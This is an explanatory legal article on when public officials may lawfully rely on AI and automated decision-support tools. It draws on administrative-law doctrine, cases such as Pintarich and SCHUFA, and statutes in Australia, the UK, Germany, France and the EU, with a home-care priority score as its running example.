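# When Public Officials May Rely on AI Decision-Support Systems: Authority, Conditions and Records

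## What does it mean to authorise an official to rely on an AI system?

Government agencies in many countries use software to help officials decide who receives a benefit, a visa or a care package, which businesses to inspect and whom the police stop. Each of these is an administrative decision, meaning a decision that a public body makes under a legal power and that affects a particular person or organisation. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends such a decision while an official formally makes it. The software may score an applicant, rank a queue of cases, summarise a file or recommend a result. When software produces the result and no official decides the individual case, the decision is fully automated.

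An official needs a mandate to rely on such a system, meaning authority to use it for stated decisions, together with the limits and conditions on that authority. Few countries set out mandates in a single statute, so officials and their lawyers mostly work them out from law that is older than the software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took up the subject in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). Public law there developed to hold human officials to account, and it is still unclear when a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a given statutory function, according to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*. New Zealand has no overarching law either, as the New Zealand Law Commission noted in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). Australia's government has assigned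 its Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

### How public power reaches an official

Authorisation starts when a legislature gives a power to an office, such as a minister, the head of a department or a licensing board. The recipient must be a legal person, either a human being or a body such as a statutory corporation. In *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?*, Miller (2023), writing as Ombudsman of the Australian state of New South Wales, distinguishes a "someone" from a "something". Software is a something, so a legislature does not grant it a power in the ordinary way, and an office-holder cannot delegate one to it.

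A statutory provision may impose a duty on an official or give them discretion, the freedom to choose among lawful outcomes. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guidance for British civil servants, explains that "shall" usually signals a duty and "may" a discretion, though courts read the word in the light of the whole statute. Officials also have room to judge when a statute sets an open standard, such as whether someone made "reasonable efforts" or is a "fit and proper person", because applying it requires an evaluative judgement.

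Ministers and department heads cannot decide every case themselves. Where the statute allows it, they may delegate, which means formally transferring the power to another person, the delegate. British ministers can also use the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case, which allows departmental officials to act in the minister's name. The law treats the officials' acts as the minister's own, so no power is transferred. The official must be suitably senior and experienced, and some decisions are so important that the minister must make them personally.

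Courts enforce these limits. In *Bourgass* (2015), two prisoners challenged their continued segregation. The prison rules let a governor segregate a prisoner for up to 72 hours, after which the Secretary of State had to authorise any extension. A standing order let senior prison managers authorise extensions on the Secretary of State's behalf. The UK Supreme Court held that they could not do so, even though they had followed the standing order, because prison governors hold an independent statutory office and are not departmental officials.

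The authorised official must also use the power properly. Judges who review a decision ask whether it fell within the scope of the power, whether the official weighed the relevant considerations and left out irrelevant ones, and whether anyone delegated unlawfully or gave up a discretion. The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021) lists all of these among the grounds of challenge. The purpose must be proper too. In 2014, the High Court quashed Blackpool council's refusal to consider a new tenancy for a law firm that had brought injury claims against the council. The council had a very wide power to dispose of its land, but it had used that power to punish the firm. In such cases, a court normally sends the decision back to the public body rather than substituting its own view.

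Fettering is the error raised most often in arguments about software. An official fetters a discretion by applying a fixed rule or result without considering the individual case, whether or not sophisticated technology is involved. In *Blundell* (2021), the British government had power to deduct "any sum", within limits, from a person's Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) to pay off court fines. Its policy was to take the maximum every time, with no allowance for financial hardship. The High Court found the policy unlawful. Officials did not have to examine every case afresh, but they had to be willing to depart from the policy when someone asked for an exception because of hardship.

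Officials may still take advice and have policies, but they may not rubber-stamp decisions. The Government Legal Department tells civil servants that a final decision needs "a genuine application of the mind" by the correct authority.

### A caseworker and a priority score

Suppose, for example, that a statute provides that the head of a care department "may" approve home care for people who need help to live safely at home. The head must consider the applicant's health, living conditions and any help from family. She has delegated the power in writing to the department's caseworkers. The department then buys a tool that processes each application and gives the applicant a priority score from 0 to 100. A caseworker sees the score beside the file, decides whether to approve care and how soon it should begin, and signs the decision.

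Formally, the legislature has given the power to the department head, who has delegated it to the caseworker, and the tool has none. But the budget is short, the caseworker has forty files to clear, and applicants with low scores wait longest. This setting is realistic, as *No more Robodebt* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports that automated decision-making is expanding across Australian aged care.

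### What software can do inside a decision

Australia's federal drafting office distinguishes five uses of software in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), its March 2026 guidance for officials who commission bills. In the home-care department they might look like this:

- **Making the decision.** The tool approves everyone who scores above 80 and sends the letter. No caseworker opens the file.
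- **Recommending a decision.** The screen shows "approve, high priority", and the caseworker accepts or changes it.
- **Supporting the official along the way**, for instance with commentary on law or policy. A side panel displays the statutory test and the department's policy on family carers.
- **Summarising or making a preliminary assessment.** The tool condenses the medical reports to half a page, or produces the priority score itself.
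- **Finding facts.** The tool matches the applicant's address against other records and reports who else lives there.

Everything after the first item is decision support in the broad sense. (The federal ombudsman's guide contains almost the same list but uses the term only for commentary on law and policy.) Decision support varies greatly in how much it influences the caseworker. A panel that displays the statutory test leaves her to judge the whole case, while a score comes with much of the judging already done, because a person or a statistical procedure has determined which facts count and how much.

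A tool with a more modest task does not necessarily have less influence. Suppose the address match shows an adult daughter living with the applicant, when she moved out last year. The caseworker thinks carefully, concludes that the family can help, and refuses the application. Although the tool made no recommendation and the caseworker exercised her discretion, the tool's mistake determined the outcome.

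British courts considered whether officials may rely on summaries before AI systems were writing them. In a 2004 case, a minister had banned a herbal substance without seeing a leading expert's full objections. The Court of Appeal accepted that ministers cannot read every paper and may rely on a summary if it contains the material facts. An AI summary that left out the applicant's two recent falls would presumably fail that test, although the case concerned a briefing to a minister.

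Canada's federal government decides which systems to regulate without grading how much they influence decisions. Under its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is partially automated whenever a system contributes to making it. Giving an officer a score, summary or recommendation is enough, even if the officer makes the final decision. This seems a safer starting point than grading influence, since "support" describes the official's formal position and reveals little about how the work is done.

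Support of this kind is common. In *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) surveyed New South Wales departments and agencies for the state Ombudsman. Of the 206 they approached, 77 replied, reporting 136 systems in use, planned or recently discontinued. Of the 99 systems the researchers could classify by technology, 45 involved structured decision-making, which suggested to them that many tools support officials rather than replace them. Full automation was rare among the systems they followed up. But they did not test how the tools influenced decisions, so we cannot tell from their findings how many of these officials were really deciding.

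### Hand-written rules and machine learning

The home-care tool could use rules written by people, or it could use machine learning. In a rule-based tool, the department's nurses might agree that living alone adds 20 points and a fall in the past year adds 30, and a programmer would enter those numbers. In machine learning, a programmer supplies past cases and an algorithm works out the weights. The tool might learn from ten years of records which applicants later went into hospital, and score new applicants by how closely they resemble those who did.

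The difference affects how anyone can check the tool. In *Automated Decision-making* (2025), Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests tagging each rule in a system with the section of the Act it comes from, so that a reviewer can compare the two. A reviewer can do this with the nurses' points, and may find that some have no basis in the Act. A learned weight doesn't come from a section of the Act, so the department has to test the model's results and ask whether "likely to go into hospital" means the same thing as "needs help to live safely at home".

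A wrong score, though, does the applicant the same harm however the tool arrived at it, which is the main reason for rules that cover both kinds of tool. Miller writes that administrative law is concerned with what a tool does and the risks of using it, whatever the technology. He expected mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct, and tools built on hand-written rules are as prone to those mistakes as any others. Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme that a royal commission found unlawful in 2023, was rule-based.

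The Canadian directive therefore covers systems ranging from simple rule-based ones to advanced AI. It excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because this involves no judgement. The European Union's AI Act is narrower. Its scope depends on the definition of an AI system, which the European Commission explains in *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The definition is meant to separate AI from simpler, traditional software, and it should not cover systems that automatically carry out rules defined only by people, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). The guidelines include some systems that reason from encoded knowledge and exclude simple prediction systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining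 Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), so the definition does not exactly follow the division between hand-written rules and machine learning.

So the nurses' points system would fall under the Canadian directive, because the nurses used judgement in choosing the points, but it would probably fall outside the AI Act. A machine-learning version would fall under the directive and, unless it was very simple, would count as AI under the Act. An agency that checks only whether a system is AI can miss other rules that apply to the system.

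### The three layers of a mandate

Whichever kind of tool the department buys, the caseworker's mandate has three layers, and different people supply them.

**Legal authority** requires a statute that allows the office-holder to make the decision and is compatible with this kind of help in making it. Permission to use tools that assist is often implicit. Miller expects the law to accept some of them much as it accepts expert advice, within limits that depend on the statute and the technology. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel requires express statutory authority for a system that itself makes decisions under legislation.

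**Agency approval** is the department's own decision that this system is fit for this work, on whatever conditions it sets.

**Individual permission and duties** concern the caseworker. She needs a delegation that covers the kind of care at issue, and tool access that matches that delegation. She also has to consider the case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that agencies be able to check users and their decisions against delegations, and that systems expressly notify officials when the final decision is a matter for their judgement.

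Canada's rules treat these matters separately. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* made the senior official in charge of a programme responsible for three separate duties: consulting lawyers from the concept stage, obtaining any required approval before launch, and training staff to review and explain the system.

Any layer can be missing while the rest are in place. Suppose the department head approves the tool after careful testing, but the supplier has built the expected cost of care into the score, and the statute does not allow cost to affect priority. The approval is genuine, but it cannot supply the missing legal authority, because legislation prevails over policy. Something similar can happen in practice. Brookes notes in *Automated decisioning sweeps across NSW govt* that in 2021 the New South Wales Ombudsman uncovered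 unlawful automated debt-recovery technology in the state government.

A caseworker with a valid delegation might also start using a free summarising tool that nobody in the department has examined. She has the power to decide, and the statute may well permit her to use a summary, but the department has never approved this tool. A third failure, harder to spot from outside, occurs when the statute permits the tool and the department has approved it, but no authorised person exercises the discretion. A temporary worker with no delegation might clear files on a colleague's login, or the right caseworker might copy each score into the decision box without opening the file.

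There is some evidence of such gaps in practice. Weatherall and colleagues obtained 26 more detailed responses about particular systems. Most respondents could point to legislation or internal policy that supported the system, but one council reported no explicit authorisation or guidance for its licence-plate recognition. Almost all the systems had technical and policy input at the design stage, but fewer than half had any legal input. A project without legal input could be approved without anyone having checked the statute. The sample is small and the agencies were reporting on themselves, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

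Australia's federal parliament has increasingly passed provisions that authorise, in very general terms, the use of computer programs for certain statutory decisions. Miller warns that agencies may treat such a provision as sufficient, even though the other requirements of administrative law and good practice still apply.

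## When does use of the system need permission from a statute?

Parliaments pass clauses like these because lawyers disagree about whether an agency could automate a decision without one. Suppose the home-care department wants its tool to approve high-scoring applicants without a caseworker, under a statute that does not mention software. Some lawyers would argue that software is a tool, and that an official with the power to decide can also choose her tools. Others would argue that the legislature gave the power to a person, and that only the legislature can let a machine exercise it.

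### Software as an instrument

Officials have long relied on instruments. A transport inspector who fines a haulier for an overloaded lorry uses a weighbridge. She may have to show that it is accurate, but no court expects her to explain its electronics, and nobody thinks the weighbridge imposed the fine. On the tool view, software that assesses care applications is also an instrument, though a more complicated one. The department chose its purpose, tested it and can switch it off, so the department is still exercising the power.

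Statutes also rarely prescribe how officials should work. They do not mention filing systems or calculators, and courts generally accept that a public body may do whatever is reasonably incidental to its functions. Section 111 of the Local Government Act 1972 makes this explicit for councils in England and Wales, allowing them to do anything that helps them carry out their functions. A supporter of the tool view would argue that if this power covers buying computers to store applications, it should also cover computers that process them.

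Another argument is that automation might keep decisions closer to what the legislature wanted than human delegation does. A department head who delegates to two hundred caseworkers cannot be sure that they all apply her policy, because some misread it, some are harsher than others, and one or two may favour their friends. Software applies the same criteria to everyone, and the designers of a machine-learning model must state its objective precisely enough to express it in mathematics.

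American case law gives the view some support. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric* (1983), the US Supreme Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its own expertise, and an agency that had validated a model could cite that ruling. But this deference applies to whether the agency had good grounds for its decision. Whether the statute lets software decide at all is a question of statutory interpretation, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) American judges have had to answer such questions without deferring to the agency's reading.

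The weighbridge comparison works best for facts. A lorry has a weight whether or not anyone measures it, and someone can check the reading on a second weighbridge. Whether a frail man "needs help to live safely at home" depends partly on what counts as safe, and somebody has to judge that.

### A power that belongs to a person

The express-authority view starts from the wording of statutes. Many statutes let an office-holder act when she "is satisfied" of something or "considers" it appropriate, and these words describe a state of mind. If the tool approves an application and nobody in the department knows of the applicant, nobody has formed the state of mind that the statute requires.

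A legislature may give a department head wide discretion because she is experienced and answers to a minister. It might have written narrower criteria if it had expected software to apply them. When an agency has to ask for a clause permitting the software, members of parliament can consider whether the criteria should be narrower. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns Australian officials that Senate committees will check whether a proposed clause covers discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether the system could fetter a discretion. An agency that relies on implied permission avoids this scrutiny.

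Those who think a statute must give permission can also point to existing legislation. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), by Australia's Attorney-General's Department, counts 46 federal Acts with provisions that authorise automated decisions. If agencies could automate anyway, these provisions would be unnecessary, and courts are reluctant to treat statutory words as pointless. But parliaments also legislate to remove doubt, and many such provisions serve other purposes, such as naming the person responsible, which weakens this argument.

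The department's paper says that agencies need no legislative authority to automate general administrative functions, such as allocating letters in a minister's correspondence system. The dispute is only about whether they need it when they use a system to exercise powers that come from legislation.

### Delegation, Carltona and their limits

Common-law judges have long held that a delegate may not delegate. Someone who receives a power from the legislature must exercise it herself unless the statute lets her pass it on, and the same applies to anyone she passes it to. The rule protects the legislature's choice of decision-maker. If a department head needs permission to hand her power to a private contractor, it would be odd if she could hand it to the contractor's software without permission.

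The rule on delegation assumes that someone receives the power. Software cannot hold a legal power, so a department head who switches on an automated system has not, strictly speaking, delegated anything. A lawyer who regards the system as a tool would therefore say that the rule does not apply. Even then, it is unclear whether anyone has exercised the power, because the department head still holds it and has not considered the application.

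The Carltona principle, which lets officials act in a minister's name, looks more promising. In the 1943 case, an assistant secretary at the wartime works ministry signed a notice requisitioning a food factory. The owners, Carltona Ltd, argued that the minister should have considered the matter personally. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene said ministers have too many functions to attend to them all personally, and held that the official's decision was, constitutionally, the minister's own. The minister had to answer to Parliament for that decision, and also for choosing the official if he gave important work to someone too junior.

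The practical need is the same with software, since no minister can read a million benefit claims. But the principle depends on an official who is competent for the task and who considers the case. Software has no rank or experience for a court to assess. The official who runs the software may well be senior enough to act for the minister, but she has considered the system's rules and none of the applications.

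Courts also sometimes read a statute as requiring a particular person to make a decision. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's 1970s convictions for trying to escape from internment. A more junior minister had considered the order for his detention, but the Court held that the statute required the Secretary of State to do so personally. Since a court may not accept a decision made by another minister, an agency would be unwise to assume that it will accept one made by software.

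### A letter that was no decision

The best-known Australian case on whether a decision needs a human mind concerned a letter template, not artificial intelligence. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest for late payment. The Commissioner of Taxation has a statutory power to remit (cancel) such interest, and had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner, in whose name an officer called Ian Celantano could exercise it. Mr Pintarich's accountant asked for all the interest to be cancelled. After talking to them both, Mr Celantano recorded that he wanted the tax paid in full while the office considered the interest.

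The tax officer then keyed some details into a template, and the system generated and sent a letter that he had not read. The letter stated that the tax office would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer could not customise the text or the interest calculation, according to Accountants Daily. Mr Pintarich had asked for the terms in writing so that he could borrow the money. His bank lent him the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of the interest.

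Mr Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already cancelled most of the interest and that the office could not decide the same request twice. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him about what the letter meant but ruled against him. They held that to decide to cancel interest, a person must first reach a conclusion in their own mind and then express it outwardly. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, because Mr Celantano had put the request aside, wrongly believing that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

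The two judges took their test from *Semunigus*, a refugee case in which a tribunal member had plainly made up his mind and the dispute was about when his decision became final. They acknowledged the difference but saw no reason not to apply the test. They accepted that the result might seem unfair and that people might now be less sure of government letters. They thought the situation unlikely to arise often, and said that anyone claiming that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion would usually need evidence.

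Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Mr Celantano had been doing his job, he had the authority to cancel the interest, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it unread. He argued that nobody could safely rely on an official's letter if the official could disown it by giving evidence about what they had been thinking, and he noted that the bank might have suffered a loss too. He also thought that the usual description of a decision as involving a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He doubted that such cases would be rare, because agencies were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

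The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, finding that it had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018). The majority's reasoning therefore stood, and it considerably supports the express-authority view. If a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion, letters produced by a tool that approves home care by itself may have no legal effect unless a statute gives them one.

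However, the case does not settle the matter. Nobody argued that software had made the decision, and both sides accepted that only a decision could cancel the interest. The majority said that its general statement might not suit every issue. Kerr's approach would not make automated decisions lawful either. He asked whether there was a decision, or at least an apparent one, that the agency could not simply ignore, and a court could still set such a decision aside as invalid. Requiring a human mind is supposed to protect people from machines, but here the majority's rule benefited the tax office by letting it disregard its own letter.

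### How an Australian deeming provision works

A deeming provision avoids this problem by treating a computer's decision as the decision of a named office-holder. An early example is section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, added by parliament in 2001, which lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's March 2026 guidance covers what drafters should now consider, and the home-care department would have to work through it roughly as follows.

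First, the clause has to identify the decisions that the program may make. According to the Attorney-General's Department, some existing Acts cover only particular decisions, while others cover any decision or other administrative action under the Act. The home-care department could ask for a narrow clause, limited to approving applicants who meet stated criteria. It would have to consult the Attorney-General's Department in any case, but it should get that department's advice before asking anyone to draft, because "needs help to live safely at home" calls for an evaluative judgement.

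Next, the clause names, by position or title, the person with ultimate responsibility, usually the minister, the head of the department or the chief executive. (The guidance requires a natural person but also allows the agency itself to be named where it has its own legal personality, which is hard to reconcile with the reason given.) The law then treats every approval the program produces as that person's own. This is a fiction, since that person will never see most of the applications, but it gives the applicant a real decision to rely on or challenge and makes somebody answerable for it. Such a clause would probably not have helped Mr Pintarich unless the tax office had arranged for the program to decide requests about interest, because the system that produced his letter was only meant to type it.

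The third step is a power to substitute a decision, so that an official can replace a wrong result without waiting for an appeal. The wording of the power determines which mistakes the official can correct. Under section 495B of the Migration Act 1958, for example, the minister may replace a computer's decision only if the program was not functioning correctly and the new decision is more favourable to the applicant. A program that applies a badly written rule exactly as written is functioning correctly, so the minister could not use this power to correct the mistake.

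Finally, the drafter has to fit these arrangements into the existing system of review. Under the guidance, the drafter should consider whether a substituted decision is open to merits review, in which a tribunal considers afresh what the right decision would have been. The drafter should also consider whether an Act requires an office-holder to review other officials' decisions personally. Otherwise, the department head might end up reviewing a decision that the law already treats as hers.

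Newer clauses tend to include safeguards. For example, the 2024 Act that set up a register of the names businesses use to send text messages requires the communications regulator to announce on its website that it has automated decisions, and under which provisions. Many older clauses only grant authority. The public can learn little about what agencies are doing from the existence of such clauses. iTnews reported that when the federal information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so.

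A deeming provision also does not change the legal test that the program must apply. Section 6A had been in force for well over a decade when Robodebt began, but it could not make that scheme's debts lawful.

### Britain, Germany and France

Britain has a comparable clause for social security. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 provides that a decision belonging to the Secretary of State may be made by an official acting under his authority, or by a computer for whose operation such an official is responsible. The effect is much as if Parliament had extended Carltona to computers by statute. The official is responsible for running the computer and need not consider the claim. The section does not exclude discretionary decisions, and a claimant who thinks the result is wrong uses the Act's ordinary procedures for revision and appeal. Parliament evidently thought the clause worth having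 in 1998. It is uncertain whether other departments need one, and this is part of what the Law Commission is now examining.

Germany applies a stricter rule to a wider range of decisions. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the agency no discretion or room for evaluative judgement. The home-care tool would fail the second condition, because the department head "may" approve care and has to assess need. Section 24 also requires an agency that automates to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss. Separate rules for tax and social security are looser, and let agencies automate fully unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it.

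The German condition has the advantage of being easy to state. An agency that sees the word "may" in the statute knows that it needs an official. Australia has no such barrier. Under its guidance, discretion is a reason to take advice, and a current disability insurance bill would expressly let computers make evaluative determinations.

But agencies can exercise discretion even when no official is present at the decision. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini argues that they increasingly do so in advance, when they design the system. The nurses who set the points in the home-care tool, for example, were exercising judgement about every future applicant. After comparing many legal systems, Ferrari Zumbini concludes that the traditional division between discretionary decisions and those the law dictates is no longer adequate. She would sort decisions into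 human, automated and hybrid ones instead. Her criticism seems right as a description of how agencies decide, but her classification would not be enough to determine when parliament must be asked, since most decisions that officials make with software would be hybrid.

France permits full automation more generally, with conditions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing but lets national law authorise them, and France did so in its 2018 data protection law. The agency must tell the person that an algorithm produced the decision and, on request, explain the main features of how it worked. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as health information, which would presumably rule out the home-care tool. On an internal appeal, the agency may not rely on the algorithm alone.

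The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld this scheme in June 2018 because of those safeguards, but added a limit. It reasoned that the agency must have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and in intelligible form how it handled the case. An agency therefore cannot base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. The same applies to an algorithm whose workings the agency has to keep secret.

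The French rule still allows machine learning. An agency could train a model, test it, approve it and then leave it unchanged, provided that it could still explain the results. A model that kept adjusting its weights with each new case could not lawfully be the only basis for a decision unless the agency checked and approved the changes. The German rule depends on the kind of judgement the law requires, while the French rule depends on whether officials still understand and control the system. The French approach deals better with the difference between a points table and an opaque model, but the German approach better protects people whose circumstances the designers did not foresee.

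### Australia's unfinished framework

Australia may eventually replace its scattered clauses with general rules. The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework in July 2023. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the government spoke to 46 interested groups and people and received more than 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) told a Senate committee that the framework would be legislative and technology-neutral, covering hand-written rules as well as AI. It said the framework should provide an "enabling environment" for automation with safeguards. In July, ministers listed the framework again in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, described this as a renewed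 commitment to the royal commission's three-year-old recommendation.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. Her policy paper behind the bill, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), argues that the existing rules leave large gaps. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide is voluntary, and the government's mandatory AI policy does not cover the hand-written rules that most automated decisions depend on.

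The bill would require a risk assessment before an agency automates significant decisions, notice and an explanation for the people affected, and a person with the power to override high-risk systems. It would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. This comes from a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Australian bills. The site shows the bill before parliament as of 7 September, the day Chaney introduced it, with no vote recorded. A private member's bill rarely becomes law without the government's support.

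According to the same summary, Chaney's bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise but would grant no new power to automate, so the 46 Acts would continue to provide that authority. The government's enabling framework might replace the authorisations in those Acts with a common clause. That would be simpler, but parliament could then stop considering whether a particular decision is suitable for a computer. Much would depend on whether the framework excluded evaluative decisions, and the government has not said whether it would.

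### Decision support without a clause

A caseworker who reads a priority score and then makes her own decision usually needs no express clause in a statute. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel requires one only where the system itself makes the decision. The German and French conditions likewise apply to wholly automated decisions.

Good reasons support this default. The caseworker reaches a conclusion, which satisfies even the strict test in *Pintarich*. Officials have long taken advice from doctors, surveyors and colleagues without a statute that mentions each of them. If every search tool or summary needed its own clause, parliament would probably pass broad standard wording that nobody scrutinised. Older clauses such as section 6A show that such wording can achieve little.

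Problems arise when an official adds only a signature. The Attorney-General's Department's list of automated processes that contribute to a decision includes one in which the computer recommends a result and the official agrees without significant analysis of her own. If the default covers this arrangement, it gives agencies a perverse incentive, because a department that openly automates its approvals has to go to parliament, while one that builds the same system and pays someone to click "agree" on forty files an hour does not. On the reasoning in *Pintarich*, it is doubtful that the person clicking has reached any conclusion about the application.

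Even a caseworker who reads the whole file inherits the judgements built into the score. Written policies also contain other people's judgements, and nobody asks for a statute before a department issues one. But a caseworker can read a policy and notice that the person in front of her is not the kind of person its writers had in mind. She cannot do that with a score of 62 unless the department shows her how the tool arrived at it.

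Other Australian rules are moving away from a sharp line between systems that make decisions and systems that help people make them. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies how they use personal information in certain automated processes. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), from the federal information commissioner's office, describes the duty as covering programs that "make or inform" decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* advises that the duty may apply even where a person makes the final decision. Chaney would include any decision that an automated process has "materially influenced". The Attorney-General's Department has suggested that some systems that only contribute to a decision affect the result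 so much that they may need the same safeguards as systems that decide.

These rules impose duties based on a system's influence without changing when its use needs statutory authority, which seems the better arrangement. Expecting parliament to pass a clause for every influential tool would be too much, but a tool used without one can still cause harm, so agencies should have duties when they use it. The home-care department can use its priority score under the existing statute as long as its caseworkers reach their own conclusions on need. If they stop doing so, the department will lack authority to use the score in this way, even if it describes the tool as decision support.

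## When does an AI recommendation count as the decision itself?

Rules for automated decisions are easy to avoid if an official's signature on each output is enough to make the decision a human one. Legislators and courts have therefore had to settle how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside the rules, or how much a system may contribute before the rules apply.

Organisations also let AI recommendations become decisions without meaning to. In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published findings on employers that use software to score job applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers thought they were using decision support, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated decisions. In one case study, a hiring manager's training required them to review every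 score, but they read the answers of "green" candidates and only glanced at "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed those rejections as solely automated, although a person had clicked the button.

Mistakes about this can be expensive. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's systems had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal. The regulator applied the provision on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22, which also binds public bodies.

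### A credit score that counted as a decision

Under Article 22, an organisation generally may not make a decision about someone "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if the decision has legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health or reliability. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Read literally, "solely" would let an agency avoid the article by putting a person at the end of the process.

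The Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to separate a recommendation from the decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused the claimant, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its statistical methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

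The Court identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software calculated scores automatically. Whether a score had legal or similarly significant effects depended on how lenders used it. The German court had found that lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Because the score played "a determining role", the Court held that producing it was itself an automated decision.

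On this reasoning, the score still counts as a decision even if a bank employee later signs the refusal. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of its logic, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the score worked. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, whether or not the person affected objects.

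The ruling applies less clearly to a department that both produces a score and acts on it. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, and a department that runs its own tool cannot blame an outside scorer when it is unable to explain a refusal. Still, the applicant faces much the same risk, and the broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many organisations are involved. A court would probably extend the ruling to such a department, at least where officials follow the score almost automatically.

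The threshold is also unclear. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. "Almost all cases" was a finding about loans, and the Court did not turn it into a percentage. An agency that refuses 80 per cent of low-scoring applicants cannot be sure whether the score counts as the decision.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

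The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union but replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the new provisions, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other factors, "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling".

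An organisation may now automate most significant decisions, provided that it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that, except where sensitive data was involved, people would lose their existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them.

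Health data falls within that exception, so a British home-care department would still face a restriction. It could not fully automate a significant decision using health data unless the decision rested entirely on data that the applicant had explicitly agreed to its using, or unless there was a substantial public interest and the law required or authorised the decision. (A decision needed for a contract can also qualify, on the same public-interest condition.)

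The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers may make regulations about what counts. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), currently gives the most detailed criteria. The reviewer should assess the case while there is still time to change the result, take the relevant data into account, and have the authority and training to depart from the output. Every person's case must be reviewed this way. Spot checks are insufficient because unchecked cases have had no human involvement.

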